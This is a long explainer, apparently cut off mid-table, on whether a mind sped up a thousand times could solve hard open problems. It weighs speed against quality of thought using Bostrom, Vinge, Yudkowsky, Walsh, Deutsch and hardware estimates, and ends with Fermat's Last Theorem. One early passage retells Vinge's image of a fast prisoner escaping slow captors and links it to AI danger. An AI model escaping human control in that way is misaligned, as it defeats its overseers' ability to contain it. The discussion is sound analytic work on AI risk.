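# Would a faster mind solve hard research problems? The objection that superintelligence needs more than thinking harder

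## The thought experiment of a mind sped up a thousand times

A speed superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that can do whatever a human mind can do, only much faster. It appears in many arguments about the future of artificial intelligence. A machine that thought like a person, but a thousand or a million times faster, could apparently do centuries of intellectual work in a few weeks. Critics reply that more thinking of the same kind would not solve some problems. The thinker may lack the ability, the solution may need theoretical concepts and results that nobody has yet worked out, or nobody may have run the experiment that would settle the matter.

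The disagreement is easiest to see in a thought experiment. A capable scientist's mind runs 1,000 times faster but is otherwise unchanged, with the same memory, habits and blind spots. The scientist has a good library and one calendar year to work on a hard open problem, such as finding a theory that joins gravity to quantum mechanics or a drug that halts Alzheimer's disease. The question is whether the scientist would solve it.

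The speed-up factor is how many times faster than an ordinary human a mind thinks, and subjective time is the time that mind experiences. A calendar year has about 8,766 hours, so at a speed-up factor of 1,000, a subjective year passes in about 8.8 hours and a forty-year career in about 15 days. During the year of waiting, the scientist has a thousand subjective years to think.

| Speed-up factor | Calendar time for one subjective year | Calendar time for a 40-year career |
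|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.3 days | 292 days |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 14.6 days |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 35 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 21 minutes |

If anything, the table understates the gap. Someone who concentrates for six hours a day, five days a week, works 30 of the week's 168 hours, so a machine that never rested would have 5.6 times as many working hours, on top of the speedup.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a description of such a mind from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a brain detailed enough to think as the brain does, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Events in the outside world would seem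 very slow to it. At 10,000 times human speed, a friend's dropped teacup would take hours to reach the carpet, long enough to read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. But people already know how to do all these things, and thousands finish a thesis every year, whereas the thought experiment is about whether a faster mind could do something nobody has managed.

### Why the answer matters

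Arguments about catastrophic risk often treat a fast human-like mind as the least that a superintelligence would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. In an online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they write that the laws of physics permit geniuses that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, even without any improvement in the quality of an AI's thinking. Strong superiority in one or two respects might be enough for a decisive advantage. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also lists speed first, with systems that operate hundreds of times faster than people and could supplant companies or nations.

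Starting from speed is appealing because most people can picture a faster person, but almost nobody can picture a being cleverer than any person. The faster person serves as a cautious lower bound on superintelligence, so the argument can seem to work without any speculation about alien genius.

If the scientist in the thought experiment fails, that lower bound is lower than it looks. Anyone who wants the machine to produce breakthroughs in physics or medicine must then give a separate reason to expect it to think better as well as faster. This affects hopes about AI as well as fears. The research group Forethought, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expects AI that can replace human research labour to compress decades of progress into years or months, which could give people much longer healthy lives. That forecast depends on whether such AI can solve hard research problems.

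A fast mind that failed to solve quantum gravity could still be dangerous. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined a prisoner locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argued that the prisoner would surely find a way to escape within some years of the prisoner's own time. Five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the captors. The escape requires no new physics, and some of the dangers that worry writers on AI are more like escaping the house than solving quantum gravity.

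### Speed and quality

Bostrom's book defines speed and quality superintelligence separately. As *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes it, a speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", while a quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, explain that a quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. The analogy is with the gap between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular cognitive capacity. A quality superintelligence can think of things no human could, regardless of how fast it runs.

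Bostrom wrote in his answer to the 2009 annual question of the website Edge that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, but that better architectures and learning algorithms, while harder to predict, might matter even more. He also thinks that a superintelligence of either form, faster or better designed, could eventually lead to the other. In Grace's summary, the two forms therefore have the same "indirect reach" but differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at as it stands.

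Vinge made much the same distinction two decades before Bostrom's book. He called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and used "strong superhumanity" for anything more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. He complained that many speculations about superintelligence seemed to be based on the weak model, when thinking about the strong one would produce the best guesses.

In practice, speed and ability can be hard to tell apart. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter considers two programs that give the same responses to the same inputs, one of them faster, and asks whether the faster one is more intelligent. Where ability has a ceiling, as with perfect play in chess, players who reach it can differ only in speed and in the information they have. Below the ceiling, when time is limited, a faster player can look further ahead and find better moves,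 and so appears more able.

The thought experiment avoids this by making the deadline so long that it hardly matters. If we set aside boredom and loneliness, the question is close to what an ordinary scientist would achieve in a thousand years alone with the library while one year passed outside.

### One fast mind, many copies, or more computation

Talk of AI "thinking faster" covers at least three different things.

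Running a single mind faster shortens serial time, the time taken by steps that must be done in order, as when a mathematician needs one lemma before attempting the next. A thousandfold speed-up would cut the time for all such thinking to a thousandth.

An alternative to speeding up one mind is to run many copies at once. Bostrom calls a system of many smaller intellects a collective superintelligence, and it does best on tasks that divide into parts. Grace gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. Groups also lose time communicating. Grace infers that a comparable fast mind can do at least as well as a collective at anything, except possibly a group whose members have different knowledge and approaches. Scott Alexander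 relies on the same contrast in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, arguing that even if hiring more researchers no longer helped, making the same researchers think faster would have to help somewhat.

Finally, an AI company can use more computation on one answer. Researchers call the computation a trained model uses to answer a question test-time compute. The model may write out a longer chain of reasoning, which amounts to having more subjective time, or it may make many attempts and keep the best, which is closer to employing copies. Either way, the model thinks no faster than before. An experiment in which a model does better after ten minutes than after one is therefore direct evidence about the effect of extra thinking time, while a faster chip by itself is not.

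### How fast does a machine think?

The largest speed-up factors come from comparing computer parts with brain cells. Yudkowsky and Soares note that transistors switch on and off billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. They then suppose that doing the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence. At a billion operations a second, transistors could do the work of a million spikes a second, which is 10,000 times the neuron's rate.

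They present the figure as a claim about what physics permits on existing hardware, once somebody has found out how to make a computer do the right sort of thinking. It is not an estimate of what a full simulation of a neuron would take. It also leaves out the computation that decides whether the neuron fires, although they would be surprised if that needed well over a thousand steps in series.

The researcher Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, had attacked comparisons of this kind the year before the book appeared. His target was the clock speed of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. The clock ticks about a billion times a second, but no useful piece of thinking fits into a tick. On Nvidia's A100 chip, even the smallest matrix multiplication (the basic operation of a neural network) takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks.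 One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical language model has on the order of 100 layers, each needing at least two multiplications in sequence, so one pass through the model takes

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds.

Each pass yields one token, a word or fragment of a word, and the next pass cannot start until that token exists. At 20 milliseconds a pass, the model produces 50 tokens a second, which Erdil says is not far from human reading speed. The chip can serve many users in the same 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't speed up any single train of thought. Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense.

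Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second has since been exceeded. Gwern Branwen's essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* cites a demonstration on Cerebras chips at 1,500 tokens a second, thirty times as fast, and lists many ways to go further, from chips with one model permanently wired in to shorter chains of reasoning. Gwern also points out that human thought is not a natural speed limit. But Erdil's main point still holds, since 1,500 tokens a second is nowhere near a billion a second. The point also applies to the brain. A neural spike is no more a thought than a clock tick is, so dividing the clock rate by the spike rate does not give a ratio of thinking speeds.

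Greater speed also involves tradeoffs. A model with fewer layers answers sooner but usually less well. One reader replied to Erdil that a chip with a separate circuit for every connection in the network could run about a million times faster than a brain, but would need about 310,000 times more silicon for a model like GPT-3.5. The counterargument was that the speed of light would limit a single chip big enough for a brain-sized network to about 300,000 clock cycles a second.

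*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, uses a more modest speedup. In September 2027 of the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each copy does about a year's thinking every week. Together they speed up algorithmic progress by only about 50 times, because the company is short of computing power for experiments.

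*Compute Forecast*, the technical supplement to AI 2027, gives a lower average for 2027, about 20 times human speed. It also explains why a company might not want more speed. On 1,000 of the chips it projects, OpenBrain could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Making each copy thirty times faster would cut total output by about 93%.

Even "20 times human speed" depends on how human speed is measured. The supplement's figures for early 2027 imply that a human thinks at about ten tokens a second. By that measure, the Cerebras demonstration ran at about 150 times human speed. Compared with a quick typist, who manages perhaps one word a second, it ran more than 1,000 times as fast, though neither number measures the quality of the text.

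The figure of 10,000 is a claim about what is physically possible and 50 is a guess about engineering, so a factor of 1,000 is neither absurd nor established for a machine that could do a scientist's work. The objection does not depend on the number, because its defenders can grant the thousandfold speed and still doubt that the scientist succeeds.

### Two claims inside the objection

Their doubt combines two claims, and a person could accept either one alone.

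One claim is that speed does not add ability. A commenter in the online discussion *Speed is the new intelligence* imagined a spell that makes a dumb person a hundred times faster, and argued that the person would not become smart, because someone who makes systematic mistakes in thinking will only make them faster. The commenter granted that doubling a smart person's speed would make them appear smarter, so the claim is about what a mind can do at all, not how much it gets done.

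The other claim is that thought does not supply data. Hutter observes that speeding up a thinker is equivalent to slowing down its environment, and tentatively suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. For the scientist looking for an Alzheimer's drug, waiting a week for a cell culture to grow would feel like nineteen years. A quality superintelligence would also have to wait for the cells, though it might need fewer cultures.

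People take three positions on the scientist's prospects, depending on how they judge these claims. Some hold that speed adds no ability, so a mind that can't reach the needed idea in one career won't reach it in twenty-five, any more than Vinge's fast-thinking dog would arrive at a human insight. Others hold that a general mind with enough time can learn what it lacks and build the missing theory itself. A third group, which includes the writer Kevin Kelly, holds that research has to wait for experiments. *Superintelligence 6* summarizes Kelly as expecting slower processes to hold up faster thought. He calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism".

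## The case that speed does not add ability

Extra time helps only a thinker who was short of time. Suppose a mathematician solves in a month a problem that a colleague has worked on for twenty years. Both knew the same theorems and the colleague had far more time, so the colleague lacked something that twenty years of work had not supplied.

People who doubt the sped-up scientist reason in the same way. They can grant that the scientist would read the whole library, check every calculation, and finish in a day any work that takes a competent person a year. But they argue that if a problem needs an idea this particular mind cannot form, the scientist would spend the thousand years rearranging ideas that were already within reach, because a speedup only makes the same thoughts arrive sooner.

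### Vinge's dog and Walsh's dog

The best-known argument for this view comes from Vinge, who asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He plainly expected the answer to be no, because he used the question to explain why a better kind of mind would differ profoundly from a faster human mind.

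Later in the same essay, he applied a similar idea to people, arguing that a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever because after a few thousand years it would repeat itself like a loop of tape. By that estimate, the scientist would not reach the limit in only a thousand years.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) turned Vinge's question into an objection to the technological singularity, the idea that machines will one day redesign themselves and their intelligence will then grow exponentially. Some believers in a singularity point out that silicon is much faster than brain tissue. Walsh answered that speed alone does not bring intelligence, and that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. He expected machines to overtake people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that speed would be the reason.

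Walsh backs this up with a 2008 remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker: "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." Pinker had just listed domed cities, jet-pack commuting and other futures that never arrived. The remark is a fair warning against treating computing power as an explanation of anything, but it gives no reason to think that a mind that already works would gain nothing from more computing power.

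Walsh returned to the dog in his book *2062*, in an extract published by Scroll.in. He writes that the dog fails because it has no complex language. It would still dream of squirrels and sticks, and its thoughts would be faster but not much deeper.

Walsh also argues that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, and that it is not clear a faster clock can replace them. In the later extract, he says those years train a person's intuitions, build common sense, and improve the ability to apply ideas from old situations to new ones.

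This premise is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. If years of experience make people intelligent, a mind with a thousand subjective years seems well placed to become more intelligent. Walsh can reply that the years have to contain something new, such as experiments and teachers, and that thinking alone in a library is a poor substitute. That may be right, but then the scientist lacks data rather than ability. The premise supports the view that research has to wait for results from the world better than it supports the argument about the dog.

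### A speed explosion from inside and outside

*Can Intelligence Explode?* offers a more exact vocabulary. Hutter calls a rapid increase in computing resources a speed explosion, and a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond the human level an intelligence explosion. He quotes an argument of Yudkowsky's from 1996 that shows how easily people slide from one to the other. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

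2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

In this sum, the speed becomes infinite after four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a literal infinity, but it matters more for the dog argument that only speed is growing.

Hutter considers who would notice such an explosion by imagining a society of software people in a simulated world. If the people and their surroundings speed up together, the inhabitants cannot tell, and inventions and fashions seem to arrive at the usual pace. If they have a window onto our world, they see it slow down, and the people in it look slower but no dumber.

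From outside, we see the society speed up. For a while we can record it and study the recordings in slow motion, falling further behind as we do. Eventually our instruments fail to keep up, and what they pick up may look like noise. Hutter argues from information theory that a society with a motive to save memory would compress its information, and that perfectly compressed information looks random. So the society's speed could grow enormously without its members or outside observers ever witnessing an intelligence explosion.

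This establishes that speed and intelligence are different quantities, but not that a fast society would fail at a hard problem. The people in the simulation experience normal progress, but outsiders would receive a thousand years of it within a year. Hutter even expects a single sped-up thinker, such as the scientist, to become more reflective and make better decisions, at least until the information runs out. He agrees with Vinge and Walsh about dogs, writing that humans are more intelligent than dogs but not faster, even if we cannot pinpoint exactly why.

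### Yudkowsky's ranking

People who expect superintelligence often accept much of this. Yudkowsky was seventeen when he went around asking what would happen once computers did the research on computers. By the time of Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he no longer thought it very probable that faster hardware would be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion. He expected better algorithms to matter more, and he summed up his view of minds in a line:

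quantity < (size, speed) < quality.

More minds help least, bigger or faster minds help more, and better-designed minds help most.

Part of his evidence comes from chess programs. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, performed 11.8 billion operations a second and had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor with about a fifth of the computing power, so better software more than made up for the slower hardware. A player rated 500 points higher should score roughly 95% against the weaker player.

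Yudkowsky also argues from biology. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but he thinks most of the difference between the species lies in how the brains work. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so he argues that if extra size had been enough, humans would have evolved from their small-brained ancestors much sooner. He adds that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. In another passage, he has an imagined speaker say that even chimpanzees that could pass skills directly from brain to brain, and so accumulate knowledge, would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years.

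Yudkowsky comes closest to saying that a sped-up human would fall short of superintelligence when he describes Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*. Its future contains plenty of human-level minds running on fast computers but, by his account, no superintelligences, so he treats the two as different things.

He still thinks speed is valuable. He attributes the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first mainly to time, because discoveries had to come one after another. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. Minds running a million times faster than ours would live through the equivalent of the years from Socrates' birth to Turing's death in about 21 hours, and he finds it absurd that they would still need eighteen months to design a better computer. His ranking therefore supports a weaker claim than Walsh's, that anyone able to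 improve either the speed or the design of a mind should usually choose the design.

### Would the dog really fail?

Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, gives the most direct reply to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He admits that the dog argument makes intuitive sense, because nobody has ever trained a dog to play chess. But he says it remains speculation until someone accurately simulates a dog and gives it a few thousand years.

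Yampolskiy is right that nobody has tested whether the dog would fail, but the opposite prediction, that it would learn, is equally untested. Ordinary dogs provide no evidence that it would, since a dog is no closer to learning the rules of chess at ten years old than it was at one. Yampolskiy's point should lower confidence that the dog would fail, but it does not make success likely.

Yampolskiy adds that long training has produced surprising results. People have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic. With new methods and more time, teachers have also taught very complex behaviours to people with severe learning disabilities who were once considered hopeless. A dog with thousands of years of training might therefore play a decent game.

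These cases show that observers have underestimated what learners could achieve before. But in all of them a teacher already had the skill and broke it into steps, and in some the method changed as well as the number of hours. Nobody can teach the scientist the theory of quantum gravity, because nobody knows it. The cases are better evidence that a limited mind can learn existing knowledge than that it can make new discoveries.

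Yampolskiy also anticipates the objection that language depends on brain structures which dogs largely lack, so a dog would need millions of years of evolution rather than thousands of years of lessons. He responds by citing people who lack most of their brain tissue but think almost normally, and patients who recover after brain damage. He infers that brain structures are more general than they seem. But these cases all involve human brains keeping or recovering human abilities, so they don't show whether a dog's brain could acquire those abilities.

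He also offers an analogy with the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to recognize live speech but could do so if someone sped it up. Live speech has to be transcribed as it is spoken, but given a recording, enough memory and the right program, the slow chip would eventually produce the same transcript. Without the right program, no clock speed would help. The analogy shows that speed can make an answer arrive in time to be useful, which Walsh's side never denied.

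The same goes for Yampolskiy's observation that most intelligence tests are timed, so a faster thinker would get a higher score. That is certainly true, but a thousand years is long enough that a time limit hardly matters, and the dispute is about the questions that a person would still get wrong with unlimited time. Yampolskiy comes close to Walsh's view in earlier work that he quotes in the same paper, where he says that better hardware will mostly speed a system up, and that a system needs new algorithms to get better at improving itself.

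### From dogs to open problems

So the dog would probably fail. Whether the scientist would too depends on how similar their positions are, and there are large differences.

A dog cannot write anything down, so it would have to remember whatever it worked out in its first century for the next nine. The scientist can keep notebooks, define new terms, and prove a result once and then rely on it. The scientist also starts with the knowledge in the library, which the dog lacks. Walsh attributes the dog's failure to its lack of complex language, an explanation that does not apply to the scientist.

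We know that chess is beyond dogs partly because we can see that it is easy for a different kind of mind. We know of no mind that finds quantum gravity easy, so we cannot tell whether it needs a concept that no human brain can hold or two hundred years of ordinary steps.

History supports the second possibility. Yudkowsky notes that essentially the same kind of human brain has produced all known technological progress. Nobody in the eleventh century had the idea of an electron or a computer program, but their descendants developed both ideas without better brains. An observer in the year 1000 who concluded that such ideas were beyond human ability would have been wrong.

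A defender of the dog argument can fairly reply that millions of people with different talents did this, not a single mind, and that new generations regularly replaced old ones. Yudkowsky quotes the physicist Max Planck's view that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a generation grows up that is familiar with it. The sped-up scientist never retires, so if Planck was right even some of the time, a thousand years in one head, with the same habits and blind spots throughout, is worth much less than a thousand years of science. This argument avoids the weaknesses of the dog argument and supports the position better.

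Comparisons between people are also closer to the scientist's case than comparisons with dogs. Yudkowsky thinks that some people probably cannot understand linear algebra, even with textbooks and teachers available. Such a person, if immortal and never bored, could in principle simulate the mathematician John von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape, and would still not understand linear algebra. The tape might eventually produce the right answers, but it would take far longer than a thousand years. Yudkowsky puts the brain's activity at very roughly 10^14 synaptic events a second. At one pencil stroke per event and one stroke a second, a thousand years of work would cover about a third of a millisecond of von Neumann's thinking, so a barrier that unlimited time could overcome can still stop someone who has only a thousand years.

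### A ceiling on learning

This case assumes that learning levels off at a ceiling set by the kind of mind doing it. David Deutsch contradicts this by claiming that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood.

In their dispute over machines that improve themselves, Walsh points out that if each improvement is half the size of the last, the total never exceeds double the starting point. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. The same sums can describe a learner if each term is what a mind learns in one year. With halving gains, the scientist learns practically nothing in the 960 years after year 40. With Yampolskiy's series there is no ceiling, but the total is about 4.3 after 40 years and only 7.5 after a thousand. The scientist could therefore fail even without a ceiling,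 because 25 times as many years would bring only 75% more learning.

Hutter notes that many AI algorithms improve with more computation, but that on realistic learning problems they tend to level off short of the best possible result. Chess programs, by contrast, gain about the same number of rating points from each doubling of computing power, according to Yudkowsky, so a thousandfold speedup adds about ten times that many. A chess program already has every concept it needs, and extra speed lets it search further. The argument that speed would not add to the scientist's ability is strongest where the search would have to go through concepts the scientist does not yet have.

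Whether a mind can acquire those concepts depends on whether it can improve its own way of learning. In 2016 Walsh wrote that people find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. But in the extract on Scroll.in he says that humans, unlike a speech-recognition program he describes, become better learners as they learn new tasks. Both statements can be true over a forty-year career, but over a thousand years even a slow improvement in the ability to learn could take the scientist past a limit that looked fixed at the start.

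## The case that a general mind with enough time can learn what it lacks

A student who cannot follow a proof in October can often follow it by June, with the same brain. People who expect the sped-up scientist to succeed apply the same reasoning to a scientist with a thousand years to think. They think the scientist has domain-general ability, the capacity to learn and solve problems in any field, including unfamiliar ones. If a solution needs a missing theory, such a mind could work out the theory and then build on its own notes as it would on a textbook.

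Some defenders of this view cite the theory of computation, which seems to imply that no idea is permanently beyond a human brain. Others cite history, in which people have repeatedly come up with ideas that were out of reach for ancestors with much the same brains.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, gives the boldest version of the computational argument. In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he expects thinking machines to be fundamentally no more intelligent than people.

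Deutsch first argued that a brain is Turing-complete, which means that with enough time and memory it can run any program that any other computer can. So the only hardware limits on human thought are speed and memory. People could extend both, because if somebody built a computer that thought faster than a brain, we could use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

Deutsch argues that people and human-level machines can understand the same things. He rejects the view that some concepts need a special kind of brain, which he attributes to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees suspects that aliens might understand things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replied that any special region of a brain would just be another computer, exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest. He reasons that an artificial device that computed the same signals could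 do the same job, so a person born without the region could have the device added.

Deutsch's argument is stronger than the scientist's supporters need. If he is right, there can be no quality superintelligence in the strict sense, only faster minds with more memory. Anyone who uses his argument to show that a fast human could solve quantum gravity cannot consistently warn that a cleverer machine would be to us as we are to ants. Deutsch's reply to Rees also does not fully apply to the thought experiment, because the scientist gets extra speed but no add-on devices.

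Patel raised an apparent counterexample. He asked whether the 21% to 24% of Americans who score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Adults at that level struggle with tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that a problem so common must lie in software rather than hardware, and that software can change. He mentioned an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, and some of his own relatives, who had to emigrate and soon spoke languages they had never wished to learn.

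Patel found it odd that the same people would choose both low test scores and badly paid work. He also cited identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adoptive parents might be responding in similar ways to some unmeasured trait. That is possible, but an unidentified trait is a weak explanation for so large a correlation. Deutsch could have replied that innate differences may affect how quickly people learn without affecting what they could eventually learn. The survey scores don't show what those adults could learn if they had several centuries of lessons.

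The main dispute is whether creativity comes in degrees. Deutsch thinks an ape's brain could hold a human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons, so apes mostly lack the program. By the same reasoning, speeding up a dog's mind would achieve nothing, and Walsh agrees. But Deutsch believes that humans already have the program that matters, the ability to create explanations, and that animals have none of it. Patel gave the example of a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle. He argued that if this is a limited form of creativity, ours may be limited too. Deutsch attributed the cat's behavior to inherited programming that copes well with new surroundings. If he is wrong and creativity comes in degrees, a human brain could be universal hardware and still not have enough creativity.

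Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* makes a different objection, that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. That is true, but physicists now understand a good deal about black holes, so our origins are a poor guide to the limits of what we can understand. Deutsch told Patel that his own claim is philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong. He argues that anyone who declares something incomprehensible should explain why, as logicians can explain why some mathematical propositions are undecidable. That is a reasonable demand, but if nobody can meet it, the question stays open.

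He also makes no promise about how long understanding takes. He said that unlimited horizons do not guarantee that we will get anywhere, and he blamed the recent slowdown in research on academic culture, including a rigidity in theoretical physics that set in during the 1920s. A reader could accept all his claims about what people can understand and still expect the scientist to waste the thousand years.

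### A superintelligence run by hand

Bostrom (1997) drew a more literal conclusion from the same theory in *Genius dogs*, a post to an online discussion list written long before his book. He asked whether enough speed alone would turn a human brain into a superintelligence, and whether it would do the same for a dog's brain.

Bostrom's argument uses the universal Turing machine, an imaginary device that can carry out any computation by following simple rules to read and write symbols on a tape. A person of normal intelligence can follow the same rules with scrap paper, time and patience. Bostrom assumed that whatever a brain or a finite superintelligence does is computable. If so, a patient person could carry out every step of a superintelligence's thinking, and could do it quickly if sped up enough. Bostrom guessed that the program might be simple enough to memorize, perhaps a few facts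 about the layout of a neural network and a learning rule.

Bostrom described how twenty poodles could collectively perform works of genius. A trainer spends a few months teaching them the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as the input and a push of the paw as the output. Someone then uploads the dogs' brains to a gigantic computer, where they run back and forth along a virtual tape and carry out its instructions, which simulate a human genius. A bored dog makes mistakes, but twenty dogs will not all get bored at the same moment, so the majority's answer counts and any dog that disagrees receives a virtual electric shock.

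Bostrom's poodle example is a joke that contains a sound argument, but the poodles supply only labour. They don't understand what they are computing. All the cleverness is in the program, which is one of the ingredients in Bostrom's recipe. Nobody can give the scientist such a program. To find one, the scientist would have to work out how to build a superintelligence before starting on quantum gravity, and it would then be easier to run the program on an ordinary computer.

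### The paper tape and linear algebra

Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* supposes a "General Intelligence Theorem" that any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. Yudkowsky, who takes Turing's universality to be the obvious inspiration, answers with his example of a person who cannot learn linear algebra but simulates John von Neumann by hand on paper tape. Yudkowsky argues that this person's own brain would still have nothing suited to handling linear algebra. He adds that an immortal mouse and most complex systems would be universal in the same sense, so universality cannot be what makes a mind good at research.

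Yudkowsky believes that a mind that could think about almost anything would need to be able to quickly give itself suitable new representations, perhaps by rewriting its own source code. Humans cannot do that, so he thinks we fall short of true generality.

A defender can reply that the person and the paper together understand linear algebra, even if the person alone does not. Philosophers make the same reply to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who doesn't know Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules. If we only want a correct theory of quantum gravity, it hardly matters whether the understanding is in the scientist's neurons or in the notebooks.

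A person working through von Neumann's thinking with pencil and paper for a thousand years would cover less than a millisecond of it. The reply therefore defends universality in principle but doesn't help a scientist with limited time.

A better answer is that mathematicians learn from each other by practising with a definition until they can use it as a single step in a longer thought, not by simulating neurons. By then the representation is in the brain as well as on paper. Able mathematicians once found negative numbers absurd, but schoolchildren now use them without much trouble. Yudkowsky describes a person for whom this process fails. It has worked many times for the scientist, though always with ideas that someone else had already put into teachable form.

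Yudkowsky concedes that all the future technologies we can now imagine seem to be within human powers of abstraction. He rightly doesn't treat this as strong evidence, since we could hardly have imagined the ones that are beyond us.

### Time and the growth of knowledge

The historical argument builds on Yudkowsky's view that the eleventh century and the twenty-first differ mainly because discoveries had time to follow one another. He mentions economic historian Gregory Clark's suggestion that some genetic change contributed to the Industrial Revolution, but considers it a small caveat.

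If discoveries depend on earlier discoveries, adding people should help much less than adding years. Yudkowsky thinks this is what happened. The number of scientists grew enormously during the twentieth century, yet he sees no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He admits he is judging most fields from a great distance, and he lists other possible explanations, such as problems getting harder or scientific institutions working badly. Still, the chipmaker Intel did not hire twice as many researchers to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. This suggests to him that Intel expected its best discoveries to depend on ones it had yet to make.

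This is encouraging for the scientist, because a fast mind can get through a long chain of dependent steps sooner. The chain may also be shorter than the elapsed years suggest. Yudkowsky jokes that the sixteen years in which he changed his mind about hardware probably contained about twenty days of thoughts that had to come in order.

The argument may support only a fast civilisation rather than one fast mind, but Yudkowsky offers one case of a single mind beating many. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who were advised by five strong players and cast about 5,000 votes on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game, but he won after four months. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions,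 which weakens the evidence. Playing chess also doesn't require developing a new theory, so the game is little evidence of whether one mind or many would be better at that.

Other parts of Yudkowsky's paper suggest that a civilisation is the better comparison for a fast AI. In a staged debate about human intelligence, one speaker observes that the ability to discover and use electricity does not belong to any single brain. Speech and writing let thinking accumulate across populations and centuries, which may explain much of the human advantage over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky likens a fast AI to a whole high-speed human civilisation in a box with slow internet access, rather than a lone spirit trapped in a statue.

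The historical record is good evidence of what a civilisation can do in nine hundred years, but it includes nobody who had that long alone. Anyone who uses it to argue in the scientist's favour has to estimate how much of a civilisation's work a single mind could redo.

### Fermat's Last Theorem as a worked example

Mathematics gives the scientist the best chance because there are no experiments to wait for. Yudkowsky calls it a field limited only by how fast its researchers think, and he cites Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of its depth.

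Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that he had found a marvellous proof, but that the margin was too narrow to hold it. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) reports the modern consensus that Fermat almost certainly had no valid proof, because the claim resisted 358 years of determined effort. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995.

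Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a 2026 document about a computer-checked version of the proof, outlines the argument. Suppose Fermat was wrong and a solution exists. From that solution one can build the Frey curve, which is an elliptic curve (the set of points that satisfy a certain cubic equation). Wiles's method shows that this curve must be modular, which means it matches a modular form, a function with a lot of symmetry. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then shows that the match would require a modular form of a very simple type, and no form of that type exists. So there is no solution.

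Almost none of this was available to Fermat:

| Theory missing in 1637 | When it appeared | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Calculus and complex analysis | Late 17th to 19th century | Makes it possible to define modular forms |
| Galois theory | Around 1830 | Describes the symmetries of an equation's solutions |
| Modular forms | 19th century | Provide the functions that the curves must match |
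| Conjecture that elliptic curves are modular | 1950s | Tells Wiles what to prove |
| Mazur's theorem | 1970s | Shows that certain symmetries of the Frey curve cannot split into simpler parts |
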